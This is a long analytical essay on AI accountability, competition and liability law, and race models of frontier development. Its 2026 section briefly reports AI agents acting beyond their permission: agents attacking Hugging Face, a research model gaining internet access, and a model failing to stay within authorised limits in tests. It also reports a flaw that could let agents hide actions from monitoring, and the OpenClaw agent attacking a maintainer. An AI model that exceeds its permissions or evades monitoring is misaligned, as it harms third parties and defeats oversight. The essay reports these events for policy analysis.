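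| Contributor | What it can truthfully say | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | It sold records without knowing that anyone would use them to judge new claims. | Disclosed how past caseworkers had treated irregular earnings |
| Developer | It trained a general model and never saw a claim. | Warned customers that it had not tested the model on benefits decisions |
| Evaluator | The developer hired it to test for hacking and weapons knowledge. | Stated prominently what it had not tested |
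| Deployer (the software company) | It could not inspect the training data. | Run the tool on old claims that appeal judges had already settled |
| User (the benefits office) | It bought an approved product and could not see how it worked. | Noticed that refusals of seasonal workers had doubled |

Every statement in the middle column concerns something another contributor controlled, and every entry in the last column concerns a step the contributor could have taken itself. If any one of those steps alone would have prevented the harm, each contributor was decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Everyone in the chain may therefore have been able to stop the harm even though nobody controlled the whole chain.

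The evaluator has a weaker excuse if it depends on the developer for its income. Thompson describes how credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to almost worthless securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. One agency earned nearly half its revenue from rating such securities in the year before the collapse. Some of the agencies' analysts knew the ratings were wrong, so the agencies could hardly claim ignorance.

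The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced this kind of analysis to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She named four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its software, its design and the handling of early complaints.

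A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two colleagues applied the four barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). A developer now often builds on data and models that other people made, which adds to the problem of many hands. Bugs are also harder to define, because a statistical system makes some errors even when it works as designed. If the benefits tool wrongly refuses 3% of 200,000 claimants, the deployer can call the 6,000 refusals an expected error rate. Thompson would still want to identify whoever decided that 3% was acceptable.

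### Whether accountability can be unachievable

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the four barriers understate the problem, because people usually treat them as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove. From 15 papers and 27 interviews, they derived 20 conditions that undermine accountability, and wrote a question to check an AI system for each one. They found 17 of the 20 in the agent OpenClaw. Five layers of contributors were involved, including model providers, add-on developers and the people who ran the agent, and OpenClaw's licence disclaimed all liability.

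Nguyen and colleagues found many conditions in the OpenClaw case, but they acknowledge that this may be because the system was unusually autonomous. They also found the papers they reviewed by searching for variants of the word "unaccountable", which was likely to turn up authors who already thought accountability was failing. The 20 questions are best used as a checklist, since they don't measure how serious each condition is.

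The stronger claim, that some arrangements make accountability unachievable whatever anyone does within them, conflicts with Thompson much less than it appears to. Nguyen and colleagues think clear roles and good records can often fix confusion within an organisation, while other conditions need new rules or different incentives, which are possible but contested. Nguyen and colleagues consider accountability impossible in principle only where the candidate for blame is an AI system, which can't experience punishment or remorse. Thompson could accept this, because he was looking for responsible people.

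In the OpenClaw case, the person who set the agent running could have prevented the attack on the software maintainer, but stayed unidentifiable for over a week. By Thompson's conditions, that person was probably responsible, at least for leaving the agent unsupervised. The failure was one of identification, which a rule requiring people to register their agents might have fixed. Nguyen and colleagues would reply that such a rule changes the arrangement, and that their claim concerned the arrangement as it was. This is fair, but "unachievable" is much less alarming when it applies only to the existing arrangement.

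### What separate ownership adds

A single firm can contain almost all the contributors in the supply chain. It might collect its own data, train the model, evaluate it and sell the finished tool, with each department blaming the next. Nguyen and colleagues coded 48 passages in their papers and interviews about responsibility spreading within organisations, and another 48 about it spreading between them. They warn that such counts don't measure how common a problem is, but the counts give no sign that this one occurs only between organisations.

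Separate ownership makes records harder to obtain, because a chief executive can order every department to hand them over, while a company can demand from its supplier only what the contract or the law allows. Nguyen and colleagues describe how each boundary between organisations brings trade secrets, missing documentation and another chance to shift blame. One engineer they interviewed imagined AI developers making the same excuse as a manufacturer that blames its supplier: "I am just using someone else's component."

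Small losses of information at each boundary add up. Suppose an investigator has to reconstruct four handovers between the five contributors. If she has a 90% chance of reconstructing each one inside a single firm, she has a 66% chance of tracing the whole chain (0.9⁴). If the contributors are separate companies and the chance for each handover falls to 70%, her chance of tracing the whole chain falls to 24%.

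But separate companies can each keep a record of the same handover. If either record is enough, and each has an independent 70% chance of surviving and reaching the investigator, she can reconstruct a handover 91% of the time and the whole chain 69% of the time, slightly more often than inside the single firm. The single firm's management could also decide to withhold all of its records. Separate ownership therefore makes responsibility hardest to trace where companies keep poor records or can refuse to share them. Liability rules determine how far a court can compel companies to share records and whether it can make one company pay for another's share of the harm.

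Most of these boundaries would exist even with only one frontier developer. Having several developers adds contributors mainly when their models work on the same task. The benefits office that sends some claims through a second model, to avoid depending on one supplier, creates a small version of this problem. The office can largely solve it by recording which model handled each claim and which caseworker approved the result.

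## How the law reaches one dominant firm and how it reaches several

Good records can show which company did what, but a court can act on them only if the company broke a rule. Competition law has different rules for one firm and for several. Liability law, which decides who pays for harm, applies much the same rules in both cases, but they can work very differently when there are several companies to sue.

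### What a government has to prove against a monopolist

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, makes it illegal to monopolise a market, but not simply to have a monopoly. The government must prove that the company has monopoly power, which courts usually infer from a large and lasting market share, and that it won or kept that power by shutting out rivals, not just by having a better product. A developer that took the whole market by training the best model would not have broken the law and could charge whatever customers would pay.

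Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can largely ignore its competitors and customers. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50%, which most US courts would consider too low for a monopoly. Abuse includes shutting out rivals and imposing unfair prices or terms. EU law therefore applies to how a dominant developer treats its customers as well as its rivals, while section 2 of the US Sherman Act covers only how it treats its rivals.

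A US court ruled in August 2024 that Google, which also develops frontier AI models, had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 37 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked for another investigation, into a plan by Google to cut off its search engine for schools that disable its AI for students. If this account is right, Google would be using its power in search to gain ground in AI, which is a standard complaint against monopolists.

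The search case also shows how slow such cases are. The government sued in October 2020, when GPT-3 was a few months old, and the court decided on remedies in September 2025, after the release of GPT-5. A dominant AI company could change a great deal in five years.

Neither law is about safety, so a monopolist that released a dangerous model while treating its rivals fairly would not violate section 2. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* therefore calls competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient, and argues that people also need remedies that work for them even while they depend on a dominant provider.

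### Why several firms can lawfully do what they could not agree to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to several firms, but it forbids only agreements. If five developers agree to raise prices, their executives can go to prison, but each can legally raise its price in the expectation that the others will follow. Section 2 doesn't apply in that case because none of them has a monopoly.

*If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), an account of the cases by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes two early US Supreme Court decisions that hinted that parallel conduct alone might prove a conspiracy. In 1954 the court ruled that it doesn't, even when each firm knows how the others will probably respond. Since *Bell v Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, or a judge can dismiss their claim before they see any internal documents.

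Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the US government's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this position in 1962. He argued that a seller with only three rivals can't sensibly ignore how they will react to its prices. A court that ordered it to do so would be ordering it to behave irrationally. The only order that would work is one that sets the price, which would turn the judge into a price regulator. Turner thought the better remedy was to change the structure of the industry, for instance by breaking up the largest firms.

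Richard Posner disagreed in 1969, relying partly on work by the economist George Stigler, as Panner (2018) notes. Stigler had pointed out that colluding firms are always tempted to undercut one another in secret, so they have to work to keep prices up. Posner concluded that high prices among a few sellers are a choice, which penalties can deter. He argued that one firm's price rise is in effect an offer, which the others accept by following, so a court could treat the exchange as an agreement and infer it from economic evidence.

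Turner's view has prevailed in the courts, partly with Posner's help. As a judge in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), Posner heard a claim that the big American mobile companies had colluded to raise the price of text messages. The plaintiffs had spent three years going through the companies' documents and questioning their staff. He ruled against them because their evidence fitted independent decisions just as well as an agreement, and because tacit collusion is legal. Hylton calls the ruling a "virtual volte-face", but it doesn't refute Posner's earlier argument, and Kaplow (2024) complains that later writers cite his early proposal without seriously engaging with it.

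In the US, this gap in the law may make a single firm easier to hold to account for shutting out newcomers, but not for high prices. A monopolist can also legally charge a high price, so its customers would have no better claim than customers of five firms that had tacitly colluded. But a company with 90% of the market would risk a section 2 case if it signed exclusive contracts for most of the world's advanced chips. If five developers each signed such a contract for a fifth of the supply, a court might find each contract too small to matter, even though together they would leave no chips for a newcomer to buy.

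### When EU law treats several firms as one

EU law can treat a group of firms as dominant even if they have no agreement with each other. The leading case is *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), about British package holidays. Four companies sold about 80% of short-haul packages, and one of them, Airtours, wanted to buy another, First Choice. The European Commission blocked the merger in 1999, arguing that the remaining three would have a strong incentive to offer fewer holidays and so push up prices.

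The Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, overturned that decision. It required the Commission to show that each company could see what the others were doing, that the others could punish a company that departed from their common policy, and that customers and outside competitors couldn't undermine that policy. Oxera's *Package deal* calls these conditions transparency, deterrence and external stability. The court found that the Commission had proved none of them, according to Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002).

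The AI developers of 2024 would probably have failed the test of external stability, since xAI and the makers of open-weight models were catching up quickly. The evidence on transparency is mixed, because developers publish their standard prices but not what they charge a ministry.

The Commission also pointed to common ownership. The same institutions owned 30% to 40% of the shares in three of the four holiday companies, which the Commission treated as a sign that the companies were already moving towards collective dominance. The court was unconvinced because the Commission hadn't shown that the investors acted together, passed information between the companies or helped run them. Unlike those institutions, the shared investors in AI also supply the developers, so a regulator would at least have a commercial relationship to investigate.

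Collective dominance under Article 102 is unlawful only if the firms abuse it, and the Commission has seldom used the concept outside merger cases. But it lets a court treat several companies as one actor, even though a group with no legal personality usually avoids being treated that way.

### When tacit collusion holds

A simple model shows when firms can keep prices up without an agreement. Suppose n equal firms set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, they share a total profit of M each period, so each earns M/n. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of M, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again.

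Each firm values next period's profit at a fraction δ (delta) of today's, profit in the period after that at δ², and so on. Keeping the price up is therefore worth:

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(n(1 − δ))

The firm will go along if this is at least M, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The high price lasts only if δ is at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. If M is 100 and δ is 0.8, each of four firms can earn 125 by keeping the price high (25/0.2) and only 100 by undercutting, so the high price lasts. Each of ten firms would earn only 50 by keeping the price high, so one of them undercuts.

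This supports Hamilton's suspicion that a few can combine more easily than many, but how many firms can collude depends a lot on how quickly they notice a price cut. If they take a year and the interest rate is 5%, δ is about 0.95, which is high enough for twenty firms to collude. In practice twenty would struggle for reasons the model leaves out, such as different costs and secret discounts.

Rapid progress makes collusion harder. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody's new model makes a developer's current position worthless, the developer's δ falls from 0.95 to 0.475, and not even two developers can collude. A growing market makes collusion easier, because a developer that starts a price war has more to lose. If profits also grow by 50% a year, δ rises to 0.71, which is enough for three developers to collude but not four. AI has had both rapid progress and rapid growth, so we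 can't tell from theory alone whether to expect collusion.

The price cuts of 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's 92%, look more like competition. Falling prices don't rule out market power, because a monopolist also charges less when its costs fall, but a monopolist usually keeps some of the saving. With the straight-line demand from the Cournot example, a monopolist with a cost of 1 and buyers who would pay at most 11 charges 6, halfway between the two. If its cost fell by 92%, it would cut its price by only about 8%, to 5.54. With other demand curves it would cut by more. We'd expect prices to fall almost as fast as costs when developers are undercutting one another.

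Developers could also collude to stay silent about each other's safety failures, which would matter more for accountability. Each might keep quiet because it expects the others to publicise its own failures if it speaks out, and no court would find an agreement. The public would then be about as badly informed as it would be with a single firm.

The ban on agreements can also get in the way of useful ones, such as a joint decision to slow down.

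### How shared liability changes the incentive to be careful

Most AI harms fall outside competition law and under liability law, which lets victims sue for compensation. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 and averts an expected loss of 100. A single firm that must pay for the whole loss will buy the safeguard, because it saves 70.

Now suppose there are four developers, and each could buy the same safeguard for its own model. Criminals use one of the models to attack a hospital, nobody can tell which one, and the courts divide every such loss equally among the developers. A developer that spends 30 on the safeguard prevents a loss of 100 but reduces its own bill by only 25, so it doesn't buy it. If none of them buys it, the total loss is 400 and each pays 100. If all four bought it, each would pay only 30. But a developer that buys it alone pays 105, which is its 30 plus a quarter of the 300 that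 the others cause.

If investigators can identify the model, the courts can solve the problem by making its developer pay for the whole loss if the developer was careless. Skipping the safeguard then costs the developer 100 again. If investigators can't identify the model, the result depends on how the courts divide the loss.

| Who pays when nobody can identify the model | Extra liability from skipping the safeguard, if the other three use it | Extra liability if the other three skip it too |
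|---|---|---|
| All four developers, equally | 25 | 25 |
| The careless developers, who must cover the whole loss between them | 100 | 100 |
| The careless developers, each for its market share only | 25 | 100 |

The middle row is a form of *joint and several liability*, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any defendant, and that defendant may then ask the others to contribute. It gives every developer the same incentive as a single firm. A court has to be willing to hold a careless company liable for harm that another may have caused. California's Supreme Court did something like this in 1948, in a case where two hunters had both fired carelessly in a man's direction and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye.

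The last row is *market-share liability*, from the same court's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills.

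Sindell's rule helps victims recover at least some money, but it does less to make companies careful when their products differ. If the other three developers use the safeguard, the careless one pays 25 for a loss of 100, and the victims go without the other 75. This mattered little for DES because all the pills were equally dangerous. AI models differ in how dangerous they are, and most US courts have refused to extend the rule much beyond DES, so it would probably help only in unusual AI cases.

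Joint and several liability also matters when one company can't pay. Suppose a court awards 100 against a start-up that was 80% at fault and a cloud company that was 20% at fault, and the start-up has only 10. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets 30. Under joint and several liability, the victim gets all 100, of which the cloud company pays 90. Many US states have restricted the rule because it is harsh on defendants like the cloud company, but it gives a rich supplier a strong incentive to check what its customer is doing. Owning shares doesn't create the same incentive. Microsoft could lose its stake in OpenAI, but a court wouldn't normally make it pay OpenAI's remaining debts unless Microsoft itself had done something wrong.

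### What the pending cases are about

In the current AI lawsuits, the victims generally know which developer to sue. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated but separate. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims. A California court is also handling a growing group of private suits. Iowa's suit includes a count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

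OpenAI's defences concern its users and its duties, not the other developers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI has blamed his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a violent patient, according to Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026). It has also asked a federal court to dismiss claims over a shooting at Florida State University. A single firm would make the same arguments, so having several developers does little to help any of them escape liability for harms of this kind.

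### Whether one firm can escape a judgment

A single firm might be too important to punish. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, because charges could hurt the economy. He was talking about several banks, so a firm can be too important to punish even when it is one of a group. Punishing it is easier if the others can take over its work, as they could when the US government dropped Anthropic.

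Liability also deters too little when the harm exceeds everything a company owns, which economists call the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose the expected loss of 100 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 10,000. A developer worth 1,000 has an expected liability of only 10, so it won't spend 30 on the safeguard. If four such developers merged, the new company would be worth 4,000 and have an expected liability of 40, so it would buy the safeguard. Liability therefore works better on a single firm, at least for moderately large disasters. If the same expected loss came from a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing 100,000, even the merged company would expect to pay only 4. No company could compensate the victims of the worst catastrophes that people fear from AI, however the industry is organised.

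A rich company may also outlast a regulator by appealing until an election brings in officials with other priorities. The nine suits against OpenAI are some protection against this, because no single election can end them all. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas that month. The new officials could drop those two suits, but the other seven would continue. This protection comes from having many forums, so it would also work against a single firm.

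Evidence is easier to get when there are several defendants. A developer that can prove its supplier was 60% to blame may cut its own bill from 100 to 40, so it has good reason to hand over the supplier's emails. Competition authorities exploit this kind of conflict by sparing the first member of a cartel that confesses. However, companies that expect to keep doing business with each other may coordinate their defence, or agree in advance that one will pay the other's legal bills. Against a single firm, a court has to rely more on employees for evidence. Whistleblowers are a valuable source, and the states' complaints against OpenAI cite several, but an employee usually risks far more by talking than a rival does.

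### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the investigation concerns risks to consumers, unlike the agency's earlier study of cloud partnerships. The FTC is relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't require it to prove a monopoly or an agreement between firms.

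In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of about 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It can compare the two firms' answers, which it couldn't do if there were only one firm. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests end in real hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. At the time of reporting, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

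On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received demands too, though the agency wouldn't name them. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it expected a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. The FTC may have good reasons for its choice, but a government that can buy from several developers can also pursue the one it likes least and still buy from the others.

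### The EU's abandoned liability proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

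This loss matters most where several companies contribute to a decision. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that a decision is harder to contest when the data, documentation and expertise are spread over several layers of contracts. Without the directive, a claimant has to work through those layers with only the help that national law offers.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, so the victim doesn't have to work out their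 shares.

But the revised directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If the benefits office's tool wrongly refused seasonal workers, they couldn't claim under the directive because their loss would be purely financial. The abandoned proposal wasn't limited to particular kinds of damage, so it could have helped them. They could still appeal against the office's decision, but to get compensation from the software company or the developer, they would usually have to prove who was at fault.

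## Why rival developers find it hard to slow down

Competition law and liability law deal with what a company has done to its rivals, customers or victims. Neither limits how fast developers improve their models. Several companies together set that pace, and each can keep to it even while thinking it too dangerous, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. In a newspaper column about a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, Sharma and Monalisa write that each company can see itself as responsible "while the race as a whole remains irresponsible".

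### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

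Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is high, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

Suppose there are five teams, nobody knows anyone's capability, μ is 2 and e is 1. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point (1/μ), and a win is worth s to it. The cost is an extra point of disaster risk, but only in the one race in five that it would have won anyway, so 0.2 points. Cutting safety therefore pays until s has fallen to 0.4, where the gain (0.5 × 0.4) equals the cost. In general, the teams settle at:

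s = μ/(ne)

If that comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

At a safety level of 0.4, 60% of races end in disaster. If all five teams took full precautions, they would all be better off, because each would still win one race in five and none of the races would end in disaster. But a team that took them alone would usually lose to one of the other four.

A lone team would win whatever its score, so skimping on safety would add danger without improving its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their assumptions imply that a lone team would choose total safety.

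Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is the second row, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

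The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

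The lone team is perfectly cautious largely because of the assumption that a team gives up only speed to be safe. A real company with no rivals would still save money by skipping tests and earn revenue sooner by releasing early. The teams also ignore everyone else's losses.

Another assumption, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the setback falls only on the participant that ignored safety, so skimping on safety makes that participant faster but also puts it at risk. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe doesn't affect each racer's choice, so only the fear of coming second matters. That would be right if the catastrophe were equally likely whoever won. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the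 catastrophe does affect the choice, because a team that cuts its own safety makes its own victory more dangerous.

### What one company's restraint achieves

The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a numerical model of three developers deciding whether to wait one more month. They face this decision during a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Waiting gives safety research time to catch up. But each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

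In Gan's main example, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the risk added up over time) by at least 8.3 percentage points. If the three developers chose one pace together to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 points. So if a month's delay lowered the hazard by 5 points, the three would choose it jointly, but no developer would choose it alone. Competing for the prize adds 7.5 points to the reduction a developer requires, and ignoring the other developers' share of the danger adds 0.5.

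When the three developers race, they complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one developer adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce the share of their computing that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

This bears on Thompson's point about the excuse that somebody else would have done it. In this example, a developer that slowed down would lower the risk by 18 percentage points, so it can't truthfully say that its restraint would achieve nothing. But most of the danger would remain, and the developer would probably lose the prize. The same is true for each of the three developers, so blaming each for its own contribution leaves most of the risk unaccounted for.

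The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that developers race at the speed he assumes. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a shared rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap is much smaller. Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

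In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, and in Gan's, each team settles on a fixed pace. But companies can watch one another and react, which gives them another way to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only a slower pace is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can last.

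Self-interested rivals might slow down without any agreement, much as firms in a tacit cartel keep prices high. In some cases, each firm's choice could depend on what it expects the other to do, so a public promise to slow down might help even if nobody can enforce it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and expecting that response discourages the rival from trying. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of rivals adds danger, because the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether real developers should be open about their progress, since developers make many decisions over several years.

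### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards it needs as its models improve. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information, in which the leader takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The pledge is therefore weakest when competitors are close behind.

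Yet developers did pause that summer, without waiting for one another. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

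OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

The September pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October. The company had tightened its security, barred internet access and set teams of agents to try to break out.

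The day before that announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again, and no outside body had to agree.

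These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can ever risk stopping first. They fit better with *To regulate or not*, where the careless participant suffers the setback. OpenAI's agents had caused trouble that customers, investors and regulators could trace to OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to deal with the problem. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg has argued that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy dangerous products.

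That incentive is much weaker when nobody has noticed the risk yet or could trace it to one company. A pause of a few weeks is also short compared with the extra 51 months under Gan's common rule. Shelving a release may not slow research at all, because the developer can keep working on the model privately. Rivals then find it harder to judge how far ahead the developer is.

### The calls to slow down together

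By the time of the September pause, there were public calls for a joint slowdown. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that controlling the pace would require. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps:

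1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither response endorsed the whole plan. The companies promised to let evaluators check their conduct, which would help enforce a limit on the pace of development, but no such limit exists.

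The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, also provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from going faster. In his model, if all three developers raised the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also put more into research, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

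In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that a law include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, as well as broader control of the pace of development. He still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Amodei also thinks competition can raise standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is a real effect that the race models leave out. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads by example only while racing to build more powerful AI itself, which encourages others to race too.

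In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should set its own pace at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Developers might accept a common slowdown because it would preserve their relative positions, but those behind might distrust it for the same reason.

A speed limit also has to be checkable. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the arms treaties that capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new AI model looks like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, so Amodei's first step matters mostly as preparation for the second.

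### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A court may see an agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly as a restriction of output or innovation under section 1 of the Sherman Act, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Restricting output is how cartels raise prices, and good intentions may not be a defence. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether output falls. He thinks developers would have been wiser to emphasise joint safety procedures and treat any delay as a consequence of them.

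Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output overall, and that the law already protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose.

Clubic also cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. Their agreement reduced the public benefit, so the case is a poor precedent against developers who agree to be safer. But it suggests that a joint safety project could become an agreement to do the minimum.

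Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes those conversations as including joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

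FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

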